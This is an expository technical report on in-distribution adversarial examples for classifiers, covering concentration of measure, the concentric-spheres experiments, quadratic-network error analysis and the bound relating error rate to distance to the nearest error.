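# Adversarial examples inside the data distribution: what theory and toy data show

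## What is an in-distribution adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to another input that the classifier gets right. In the usual example, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, but gives it a different label after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, credit the first demonstrations to two groups working in 2013. They write that over the following years researchers proposed a series of defenses that others quickly broke, including a batch from a single conference in 2018.

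An in-distribution adversarial example is an input that the data source could have produced and that a model gets wrong, even though the model gets a very similar input right. Researchers have never agreed on what causes adversarial examples. One common explanation is that the altered images contain pixel patterns no camera would record, so the network never learned what to do with them. Two papers from 2018 describe mathematical settings where this can't fully explain the errors, because the misclassified inputs can be in-distribution. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues) studies points on two concentric spheres. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi) studies images from a smooth generative model, a function that turns random numbers into pictures. In both settings, in-distribution adversarial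 examples exist because of the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

### The data distribution and the error set

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of n numbers, which makes it a point in n-dimensional space. For images, n is large. Even a colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is a point in 27,648-dimensional space. Unless stated otherwise, closeness between two inputs means straight-line distance in that space.

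The data distribution, written μ, is the probability distribution from which training and test inputs both come. For any set A, μ(A) is the probability that a random input falls in A. The support of μ is the set of inputs it can produce. If the data are random points on the surface of a ball, the support is that surface, which excludes the ball's interior and everything outside the ball.

Suppose that every input x has one correct label, c(x). The error set E contains every input where the classifier's prediction h(x) differs from c(x). The probability that a random input falls in E, written μ(E), is the true test error, which a finite test set can only estimate. The average distance from a random input to the nearest point of E is written dist(E).

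Gilmer and colleagues describe the puzzle of adversarial examples with these two quantities. For an accurate model, μ(E) is tiny, and measurements show that dist(E) is tiny too, even though one would expect a typical input to lie far from any error when errors are so rare. One network they trained on the spheres made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search still found mistakes close to randomly chosen points.

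In high dimensions, a single solid region of small probability can lie close to nearly every input. A network's errors can therefore be near most inputs without being scattered among them, so their closeness doesn't imply that a defect in training scattered them. Maps give the wrong intuition because they have only two dimensions. A lake that covers a millionth of a country is far from most of its inhabitants, and the same area of water could be near everyone only if it were split into many scattered ponds.

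### Inside and outside the support

Fawzi and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring how far an input is from one that the classifier labels differently, and they illustrate the difference with data on a circle. Their generator, the function that produces the data, takes a random number z and returns the point (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), so every input it produces lies on the circle. The space of possible z values is called the latent space, and here it is a line.

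Suppose x is a point on the circle, and we search for the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If we search the whole plane, we find an unconstrained adversarial example. It may lie just off the circle, where no data point ever falls and the classifier therefore had no training data. If we search only the circle, we find an in-distribution adversarial example. Fawzi and colleagues call the distances from x to these two points its unconstrained robustness and its in-distribution robustness. The unconstrained distance is never larger, because the circle is part of the plane. A theorem that shows the in-distribution distance is small therefore shows that both are small.

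The distinction affects which defenses can work. Gilmer and colleagues cite several defenses whose designers assumed that adversarial examples lie off the support. A defender who makes that assumption can reject inputs that do not resemble the data, or move each input to the nearest data-like point before classifying it. Neither measure prevents an error on the support, because the input already resembles the data.

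A point can lie in the support and still belong to a region that random sampling practically never reaches. For example, every sequence of 500 fair coin tosses has the same probability, 2 to the power −500, but the sequences with more than 325 heads have a combined probability below one in a hundred billion. A classifier that failed on exactly those sequences would pass any test on randomly sampled sequences that a laboratory could realistically run, even though every failure would be in the support.

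The spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have the same property, because the probability density is uniform over them. A misclassified point is as likely as the correctly classified point next to it, but the region of errors as a whole has low probability. Random test points rarely land in that region, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for it, so a network can do well on a test set and still fail under attack.

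### Three definitions of failure

Suppose an attacker moves x to a nearby point x′. Whether the classifier "fails" there depends on which label we compare its answer h(x′) with, and papers have used different ones. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the literature by this choice in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* and found three main definitions. The last column of the table applies each definition to the small example below.

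| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example when | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x): the classifier's answer changes | Yes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer differs from the correct label of the original | Yes |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer differs from the correct label of the new point | No |

All three definitions are in use. Fawzi and colleagues use prediction change, as did the 2013 paper that made the subject popular. Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, comparing the classifier's new answer with the class x came from. Gilmer and colleagues use the error-region definition, measuring the distance to the error set.

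The definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input x and the correct label is the same for x and x′. Both conditions usually hold for photographs and very small changes, because a good network is right about most pictures and a change that nobody can see does not turn a cat into a dog. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three definitions are nearly equivalent in practice. In a theorem about arbitrary data, neither condition is guaranteed, and the definitions can disagree completely.

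Diochnos and colleagues use a simple learning problem in which the inputs are strings of bits and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. Suppose the correct label of an eight-bit string is 1 if bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1, and 0 otherwise, and the classifier has learned exactly this rule, so it makes no errors. The correct label of 10101010 is 0 because bit 8 is 0. Flipping that bit gives 10101011, whose correct label is 1, and the classifier outputs 1.

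The classifier's answer has changed, so the new string is an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition. The answer also differs from the original string's correct label, so the new string meets the corrupted-instance definition too. But the answer is correct for the new string. The classifier's error set is empty, so no number of bit flips can reach it and the error-region robustness is infinite. The prediction-change robustness is small. For a rule that uses k bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs k/2 + 2^(−k) flips on average to change the answer, or 1.625 flips for the three-bit rule. The attacker has only crossed the true class boundary, where the correct label itself changes.

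The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the correct rule uses only two bits, but the classifier has learned a rule that requires twenty bits to be 1. Changing the classifier's answer takes about ten flips on average, so it looks robust under the prediction-change definition. Diochnos and colleagues also prove that reaching an input the classifier gets wrong takes at most three flips on average, because the input only has to satisfy the short correct rule and fail the long one. They report that Find-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces such overlong rules for a large set of targets. They recommend the error-region definition for general use because it is the only one that guarantees that an adversarial example is a mistake.

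The choice of definition determines what a theorem shows. An impossibility theorem under the error-region definition applies only to classifiers that already make some errors. A theorem under the prediction-change definition can also cover perfect classifiers. In that case, it shows that the true classes lie so close together that a small step can turn a member of one class into a member of another. This is a fact about the data and may not be a flaw in the classifier. From here on, "adversarial example" has the error-region meaning unless a result relies on one of the other two definitions.

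### Where the points of a high-dimensional sphere lie

The geometry behind the 2018 results starts from the variance of a single coordinate. If a point with coordinates x₁ to xₙ is picked uniformly at random from the unit sphere in n dimensions, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each square has the same average, which is 1/n, and each coordinate is as often positive as negative, so a single coordinate has mean 0 and variance exactly 1/n.

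Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is also approximately normally distributed when n is large. One can generate such a point by drawing n independent standard normal numbers and dividing each by the length of the resulting vector. The squared length is a sum of n terms that average 1, so the length is close to √n and hardly varies between draws. Each coordinate is therefore nearly a standard normal number divided by √n. Gilmer and colleagues checked this approximation numerically at n = 500 and used it in their proof.

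In three dimensions, the first coordinate is spread evenly between −1 and 1. With n = 500, its standard deviation is about 0.045, and about 99.7% of points have a first coordinate within 0.135 of zero. If the first coordinate is treated as height above an equator, nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around that equator. The same is true for any other choice of axis.

### How sets grow

The ε-expansion of a set A is A together with every point within distance ε of it, and the usual notation for it is A_ε. The idea links the two numbers that describe an error set. The inputs with an error within reach of an attacker who can move them by ε are exactly those in E_ε, so their share is μ(E_ε). Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define adversarial risk as this share. They also recover the average distance from it:

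dist(E) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − μ(E_ε)) dε

If the expansions of E quickly cover nearly all of the data distribution as ε increases, the integrand drops quickly to zero and dist(E) is small. The puzzle about errors therefore becomes a question of how fast sets grow as ε increases.

The easiest example is a half-sphere. Let A be the southern half of the unit sphere, where the first coordinate is at most 0, and let ε be 0.1, with distance measured along the surface. (The straight-line distance is always shorter, but at this scale by less than one part in a thousand.) A point 0.1 north of the equator has a first coordinate of sin 0.1, or about 0.0998. The expansion of A is therefore the set of points whose first coordinate is at most about 0.0998, in any number of dimensions.

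For n = 3, the coordinate is spread evenly over an interval of length 2, so the expansion covers (1 + 0.0998)/2, or about 55%, of the sphere. For n = 500, the same 0.0998 is 2.23 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable stays below that level with probability 0.987, so the expansion covers about 99% of the sphere. The same step adds much more in 500 dimensions because nearly all of the northern half lies within that distance of the equator.

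No subset of the sphere with the same probability as a half-sphere grows more slowly than the half-sphere does. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality. The classical isoperimetric inequality states that the round sphere has the least area of all closed surfaces enclosing a given volume. Area determines how much volume a body gains when it swells by a very small amount. The version for subsets of the sphere uses caps. A cap is the part of a sphere that a flat cut slices off, such as a half-sphere or everything north of some latitude. This version, which goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy, states that a cap has the smallest ε-expansion of all subsets with a given probability, for every ε.

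The half-sphere is the cap with probability one half, so at least about 99% of the points on the 500-dimensional sphere lie within 0.1 of any set that covers half of it, whatever the set's shape. Breaking a set into pieces or giving it a ragged outline only brings it closer to more of the sphere. The same comparison holds between small sets and small caps, and Gilmer and colleagues apply this version to error sets.

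Mathematicians summarise this behaviour with the concentration function. For a distribution μ, α(ε) is the largest probability that can remain outside A_ε when A has probability at least one half:

α(ε) = 1 − inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }

On the sphere, the half-sphere is the worst case, so the worked example gives α(0.1) as about 0.45 for n = 3 and about 0.013 for n = 500. Shafahi and colleagues quote a general bound, α(ε) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2), which is somewhat loose. At n = 500 and ε = 0.1 it guarantees coverage of about 95%, when the true figure is nearer 99%, and at n = 3 it guarantees less than the half-sphere covered at the start. The bound is useful for its exponent. Because n multiplies ε² there, the distance a half-sized set must be expanded to cover a fixed share of the sphere shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

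When α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows, every set of non-negligible probability is close to almost all points. This property is called concentration of measure, and many familiar distributions have it in high dimensions. Mahloujifar and colleagues study a class of these distributions called normal Lévy families, for which α(ε) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂ε²n) for constants k₁ and k₂.

A large n does not guarantee concentration. Suppose the data form two equally likely clusters a distance of 1 apart. Expanding one cluster by 0.1, or even 0.9, includes none of the other, so α(ε) stays at one half until ε spans the gap, in any number of dimensions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds a similar caution to a textbook account of the sphere argument, noting that real images are not uniformly distributed on a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension.

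### The same inequality for Gaussian data

Generative models usually start from Gaussian noise, so the analysis by Fawzi and colleagues relies on an inequality for the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, where d is the dimension of the latent space. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a single standard normal variable, so Φ(a) is the probability of a value below a. If a set has probability Φ(a), its η-expansion has probability at least Φ(a + η). This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in the 1970s and Christer Borell proved independently.

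Among sets of equal probability, half-spaces grow the least when expanded, as caps do on the sphere. The half-space of points whose first coordinate is at most a has probability Φ(a). Expanding it by η moves its boundary from a to a + η, so its new probability is exactly Φ(a + η), the minimum for any set that starts with probability Φ(a).

The dimension d does not appear in this inequality, but it affects how large a step is relative to the vectors. A set of probability one half has a = 0, so expanding it by 2 raises its probability to at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, in any number of dimensions. A typical Gaussian vector has length close to √d, so a step of 2 is about a fifth of that length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 reduces the step to 2/√d, which matches the 1/√n scaling on the sphere.

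### Two meanings of "concentrated"

Papers on adversarial examples use "concentrated" in two senses with nearly opposite implications for robustness, so their results can seem to contradict each other. Mahloujifar and colleagues call a space concentrated when it exhibits concentration of measure, and they prove that a classifier with a constant error rate on such a space cannot be robust. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call a distribution concentrated when most of its probability sits in a region of exponentially small volume, meaning that some set S has probability at least 1 − δ and volume at most C · exp(−nε). They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this sense.

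Data spread evenly over the unit cube in n dimensions have concentration of measure but are not concentrated at all in the sense of Pal and colleagues. The first is true because, by an inequality that Shafahi and colleagues prove, more than 99% of the cube lies within distance 1 of any set that fills half of it, although the cube's diagonal has length √n. The second is true because a region that holds 99% of the probability must fill 99% of the volume.

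Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid the clash by calling the small-volume property "localized". This report does the same, using "concentration of measure" for the growth of sets and "localized distribution" for a distribution with most of its probability in a region of exponentially small volume. A distribution can have both properties. For example, uniform data on a sphere's surface are as localized as data can be, because the surface has no volume in the space around it, and they also show the full effect of concentration of measure when distances are measured along the surface.

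## What happened when networks were trained on two concentric spheres?

In the 2018 workshop paper *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained neural networks to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they came from. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one has radius 1.3. For each input, they chose either sphere with equal probability and picked a point uniformly at random from its surface. In most experiments, the points had 500 coordinates.

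Comparing the length of the input with 1.15, halfway between the two radii, is enough to solve this task. The researchers wanted a task this simple because nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, so there is no sure way to tell whether a camera could have produced an altered picture. A person also has to judge whether the alteration changed the correct label. On the spheres, the density is known and uniform, and a point's length determines its label. A perfect boundary exists, and the experimenter can generate unlimited fresh data and make the task harder or easier by changing the number of dimensions or the gap between the spheres.

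### The manifold attack

The surface on which data lie is often called the data manifold, and here it consists of the two spheres. Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors without ever leaving it. Their manifold attack starts at a random point x on a sphere of radius r and repeats two operations:

x ← x + η∇L(x), then x ← r · x/‖x‖

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient ∇L(x) points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The first operation moves the point towards an error and slightly off the sphere. The second rescales it to its original length, which puts it back on the sphere.

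The label depends only on a point's length, which the search keeps fixed, so the label cannot change. Any misclassified point the search reaches is therefore an in-distribution adversarial example, and nobody has to judge whether it still looks like its class.

The distance from the starting point to the first error found is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, since the search may have missed a closer one. Averaging this distance over many starting points gives an estimate of dist(E) that can be too high but, apart from sampling noise, not too low.

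### Results for a ReLU network

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ReLU units on 50 million points with n = 500. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, so its true error rate was below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence.

The manifold attack still found errors, at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, two random points on the inner sphere are typically √2 (about 1.41) apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The errors were also closer, on average, than the other sphere, which is 0.3 away.

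The distance to the nearest error hardly varied between starting points, so the mean of 0.18 is also roughly the step size at which an attacker succeeds on half of all inputs. The mean distance levelled off at about this value, even as further training brought the network's loss on new data below 10⁻⁹.

Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in other dimensions, each time running 1,000 steps of the attack from 100 random starting points. With n = 100, the mean distance levelled off at about 0.7. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the networks improved until the attack found no errors. Some may still have existed, because a gradient search can stall or move in the wrong direction, and these networks were too accurate for random sampling to show whether any errors remained. The runs do show that errors became much easier to reach as the dimension rose, although the task's rule stayed the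 same.

### Errors opposite the training points

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found errors on concentric spheres without searching for them. They trained a very wide ReLU network to distinguish two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point straight out or in to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of the moved points.

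Each projected point lies only 0.1 from a training point. Because the distribution on each sphere is uniform, the projected set has the same distribution as an ordinary training set, so a person who did not know the training data could not distinguish it from a fresh random sample. Yet the network's error was near zero on fresh samples and 100% on the projected set. These count as errors only under the error-region definition, because the correct label changes when the point moves but the network's answer stays the same.

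Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this failure to the network's bias terms, the constants that its units add to their weighted inputs. A ReLU network needs biases for its label to depend on the input's length. Without them, multiplying the input by 1.1 multiplies the output by 1.1. The sign of the output, which decides the label, is therefore the same for a point and its projection onto the other sphere, so the network must misclassify one of them.

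They analysed infinitely wide networks with a single bias, at the output. If x has length r and its projection x̃ has length r̃, the outputs satisfy

f(x̃) = (r̃/r) · f(x) + β²(1 − r̃/r) · γ

where β sets the size of the output bias and γ depends on the training set but not on x. On each sphere, the last term shifts every output by the same amount, so whole classes of projected points flip together. As the training set or the bias grows, accuracy on the projected points jumps from zero to one class correct, and then to both classes correct. The jumps came at the predicted sample sizes in tests on 100-dimensional spheres, and a larger bias also removed the errors in an ordinary network with 1,000 units per layer.

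Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from data in which length is the only useful information, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. Their remedy concerns points directly opposite the training data and doesn't explain the errors that the manifold attack finds by moving along a single sphere. Those errors remained after training on 50 million points.

### A network whose errors can be calculated

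The boundary of a ReLU network in 500 dimensions is too complicated to write down. Gilmer and colleagues therefore turned to a simpler model that they call the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The output adds up these squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a bias b:

l(x) = w‖Wx‖² + b

W is the matrix of weights, with one row for each hidden unit. A positive output means "outer sphere".

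Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V preserve lengths and Σ stretches each coordinate i by a factor sᵢ. Let z = Vᵀx, which is x in rotated coordinates. U does not affect the length of Wx, so ‖Wx‖² is the sum of sᵢ²zᵢ². Setting the output to zero then gives the decision boundary:

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, with αᵢ = −w·sᵢ²/b

When all the coefficients are positive, the decision boundary is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with a half-width of 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if the ellipsoid fits between them.

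On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σ αᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients and stays at or below 1 everywhere exactly when no coefficient exceeds 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R², with R = 1.3, so Σ αᵢzᵢ² stays at or above 1 everywhere exactly when no coefficient is below 1/R². Leaving aside points exactly on the decision boundary, the network makes no errors if and only if every αᵢ lies in the interval [1/R², 1], which is about [0.59, 1].

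A single coefficient outside the interval guarantees errors, because the ellipsoid then cuts into the inner sphere along that axis (if the coefficient is above 1) or sticks out through the outer sphere (if it is below 0.59). Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, describe the error set as the mismatch between this ellipsoid and a ball of radius 1.15. They also considered an attacker who can only submit inputs to the network and read its answers. An ellipsoid in n dimensions has on the order of n² parameters, so they expect about that many queries to be enough. For a simplified model whose error set is a single randomly placed cap, they proved that the number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to n.

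### How many coefficients can be wrong?

The formula for the boundary also gives an estimate of the test error. Let z = u/‖u‖ be a random point on the inner sphere, with independent standard normal uᵢ. The network misclassifies it when Σ αᵢuᵢ²/‖u‖² is greater than 1. Multiplying by ‖u‖², which is the sum of the uᵢ², turns this condition into

X = Σ (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0

X is a sum of many independent terms. By the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, provided that no few terms dominate. Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the mean and variance of X are

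m = Σ (αᵢ − 1) and σ² = 2 Σ (αᵢ − 1)²

and the error rate on the inner sphere is approximately 1 − Φ(−m/σ). The same steps for the outer sphere replace αᵢ with R²αᵢ and count an error when the sum is negative.

This estimate depends on the coefficients only through two totals. If their average is well below 1, m is negative and its size grows in proportion to n, while σ grows only in proportion to √n. In high dimensions, a random point then almost never falls on the wrong side, whatever the individual coefficients are. Coefficients that are too large cancel against ones that are too small, because a random point spreads its length over all the axes.

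In an extreme example, n = 500, half the coefficients equal 1.1 and the other half equal 0.5, so all 500 are outside the permitted interval. On the inner sphere m is −100 and σ is about 11.4, so a random point would have to be nearly nine standard deviations from the mean to be misclassified. The estimated error is about 10⁻¹⁸ on the inner sphere and 10⁻¹⁹ on the outer one. Yet a typical inner point needs to move only about 0.36 along the sphere to be misclassified, if the move makes the coordinates with coefficients of 1.1 larger in magnitude and the others smaller.

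Estimates this small are rough because the normal approximation is least reliable far from the mean. In this example, the Chernoff bound on the tail probability shows that the true error on the inner sphere is below 10⁻³¹. The published error rates for trained quadratic networks use the same normal approximation, so their exponents are also rough.

### What training produced

Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on 500-dimensional data under two conditions. With an unlimited supply of fresh points, every coefficient ended up inside the interval, so the network made no errors anywhere on either sphere.

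Training on a fixed set of one million points produced a network that made no mistakes on random test points, but the attack found errors, and well over half of the network's 500 coefficients were wrong. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for this network: 325 coefficients outside the interval with an estimated error of 10⁻²⁰, and 394 with an estimated error of 10⁻¹¹. Either error is too small for any feasible random test to detect. Głuch and Urbanke repeat the 10⁻²⁰ figure and add that an attacker succeeds on half of all inputs with steps of about 0.18.

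In another run, the researchers started with a perfect network by choosing initial weights that put every coefficient inside the interval. As training continued, the average loss on test data fell, but the largest loss that the attack could find rose, and the network began to make errors.

The two losses can move apart because cross-entropy, the training loss, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about points it already classifies correctly. Its gradient therefore does not vanish at a perfect solution, and training continues to change the coefficients in whatever way increases confidence on typical points. Points concentrated along one bad axis are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so training does very little to keep any single coefficient inside the interval.

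### Ignoring most of the input

A network can reach a very low error rate even when most of its input coordinates don't affect its answer. Gilmer and colleagues considered a model that sums the squares of only the first k coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. On a high-dimensional sphere, a large random subset of the coordinates accounts for a nearly constant share of the squared length, so the partial sum is a good predictor of the full squared length.

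They report that such a model with 2,000 input coordinates can ignore 62% of them and still have an estimated error of 10⁻¹⁴. That figure looks too low for radii of 1 and 1.3. Under the same normal approximation, keeping the remaining 760 coordinates and choosing the best threshold gives an error nearer 10⁻¹⁰. Even at that rate, a test on 20 million random points would almost certainly find no mistakes.

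A quadratic network needs at least as many hidden units as inputs to classify every point on the two spheres correctly, because with fewer units some of its coefficients must be zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained one with 1,000 hidden units, half the number required, on 2,000-dimensional spheres. Its estimated error rate was 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. A network that is far too small to classify every point correctly can therefore still make errors too rarely for an ordinary test to detect.

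Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, used these ignored directions to construct errors directly. They trained a quadratic network with 90 hidden units on 100-dimensional spheres of radius 0.8 and 1, using 64 million random points, and measured an error rate below 10⁻⁴. At least ten input directions could not affect its output. Moving any point on the inner sphere along those directions until it reaches the outer sphere leaves the output unchanged, so the network still classifies the point as inner.

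For a typical point, this takes a move of about 0.4, twice the gap between the spheres. The usual attack is the reverse, a small change that alters the network's answer but not the correct label. Tang and colleagues argue that the usual attack exploits features that affect the network's answer but should not, while theirs exploits features that should affect the answer but do not.

### Which explanations did the spheres contradict?

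In 2017, *PixelDefend* proposed that adversarial examples "largely lie in the low probability regions" of the training distribution. The spheres are a counterexample to any general version of this claim, and to the assumption behind defenses that look for inputs off the support. Every error that the manifold attack finds lies on the spheres and has the same density as the data around it. *PixelDefend* was about images, so its hypothesis could still be right for them, but adversarial examples don't have to lie off the data manifold.

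Ordinary overfitting, in which a network fits its training points well and new points badly, does not explain the ReLU result either. That network's loss on new data was below 10⁻⁹, yet errors remained 0.18 away. The amount of data did matter for the quadratic network, which was perfect with unlimited data and flawed with a million points. But even the flawed version performed well on random test points, so it lacked the usual sign of overfitting.

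Another explanation, which Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed in 2014, was that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The quadratic network had adversarial examples even though its output is a sum of squares, which is not linear. Near-linearity may contribute to the problem in image models, but adversarial examples can arise without it.

The quadratic network trained on unlimited data had no errors on the spheres for an attacker to find. This contradicts Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who credit the spheres paper with showing that adversarial examples exist "even for an optimal classifier". *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that a network built to give the same answer under every rotation would need just one training point from each sphere. For classifiers that do make errors on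 the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far those errors can be from a typical point.

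## Why does a tiny error rate put an error near almost every point?

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on the concentric spheres, a classifier's error rate limits how far away its errors can be. Take any classifier that makes some errors but is right on at least half of the inner sphere. Let E be the set of inner-sphere points it gets wrong, and let μ(E) be the share of the inner sphere that E covers. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest point of E satisfies

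dist(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n)

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction μ(E) of a normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1%, it is 2.33. The O(·) allows for a constant factor, which is very close to 1.

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier's architecture, its training or the shape of E. Its proof first shows that errors are farthest from a typical point when they form a cap, and then calculates that distance.

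### Why a cap is the worst case

The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for caps, which Gilmer and colleagues take from *The Dimension of Almost Spherical Sections of Convex Bodies* by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. By this inequality, if a closed set A and a cap B have the same probability, then μ(A_ε) ≥ μ(B_ε) for every ε > 0.

The average distance from a point on the sphere to a set is the integral, over ε, of the share of the sphere outside the set's ε-expansion. At every ε, that share is no larger for an error set A of any shape than for a cap B of the same probability. The errors are therefore at least as close as the cap on average, or dist(A) ≤ dist(B).

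### Where the edge of the cap lies

Place the cap around the north pole, so that it contains the points whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. The first coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n. The cap therefore has probability μ(E) when

h ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n

The published proof sketch uses Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) here, which has the wrong sign for error rates below one half. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the correct expression for a cap of fixed probability, with a relative error that goes to zero as n grows.

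In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere ends at latitude 78.5°, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% extends down to latitude 6°, because nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator.

The normal approximation needs care when the error rate is tiny. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, bounds the approximation's error by C/n for a constant C. At n = 500, an error of that order could be far larger than a probability of one in a million.

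A bound that Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere*, prove for every n above 2 avoids the problem. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, its ε-expansion, measured along the surface, leaves out at most ½ · exp(−nε²/2). Expanding the southern half-sphere by an angle ψ leaves out exactly the cap north of latitude ψ. A cap of probability μ(E) therefore has its edge at a latitude, in radians, of at most

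ψ ≤ √((2/n) · ln(1/(2μ(E))))

For a 1% error rate and n = 500, the bound is 0.125, while the true latitude is 0.104. The bound is looser than the normal approximation, but it holds for every error rate below one half, so the theorem's 1/√n scaling does not depend on the approximation.

### From the edge to the average distance

The shortest route along the surface from a point outside the cap to its edge runs due north. If the point has latitude λ, the route has length ψ − λ. By symmetry the average latitude of a random point is zero, so the average of ψ − λ over the whole sphere is ψ.

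One correction remains. For points inside the cap, ψ − λ is negative, but their distance to the cap is zero. Writing a for Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) and f for the density of the standard normal distribution, the corrected average is

dist(cap) ≈ [a + f(a) − a · μ(E)] / √n

At a 1% error rate, a is 2.326 and the correction f(a) − a · μ(E) is only 0.003, so for small error rates the average distance is very nearly a/√n, the theorem's expression. The correction matters only when errors are common. For example, if half of the sphere is misclassified, a is zero but the average distance is about 0.4/√n.

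Gilmer and colleagues' sketch gives the distance from a point at height x₁ to the cap as √2 · (h − x₁), which has an extra factor of √2. The straight-line distance is (h − x₁)/cos m, where m is the latitude midway between the point and the cap's edge. The factor 1/cos m equals √2 when m is 45°, for example when the point is on the equator and the cap has shrunk to the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all points and the edge of a 1% cap lie so close to the equator that cos m is almost 1, so the distance is close to h − x₁.

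A constant factor of √2 doesn't affect an O(·) statement, but it would raise the 1% figure from 0.104 to 0.147. The curve that Gilmer and colleagues plotted omits the √2 and closely matches the average distances they measured for actual caps using a million random points.

### The numbers in 500 dimensions

The table gives the largest average distance that each error rate allows on the inner sphere when n = 500.

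| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.104 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.41 |

Individual distances don't vary much around these averages, because the latitude of a random point has a standard deviation of only 0.045. With a 1% error rate, at least 98% of the inner sphere lies within 0.2 of an error, regardless of the error set's shape.

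The bound on distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it from 0.104, its value at a 1% error rate, to 0.208 requires an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, roughly 6,000 times lower. At a fixed error rate, the bound halves whenever the dimension n quadruples.

The ReLU network from the training experiments made no mistakes on its random test points, about 10 million of which were on the inner sphere. At 95% confidence, its error rate there could be as high as 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the bound is about 0.22, consistent with the average distance of 0.18 that the attack found.

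However, the errors were closer than the theorem requires. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000 points, which is about 90 times the highest error rate compatible with the test.

The gap is wider for the quadratic network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰. The bound allows an average distance of 0.41 to the nearest error, but steps of about 0.18 reach an error from half of all inputs. For networks this accurate, the error rate alone does not explain why errors are so close.

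### Sixty trained networks

A trained network's errors could be much closer than the theorem's maximum distance if they were scattered over the sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained models. They used three architectures: a ReLU network with two hidden layers, a ReLU network with eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters, and the quadratic network. They trained each architecture four times on each of five training set sizes, and measured the error rate and average distance at several points during training.

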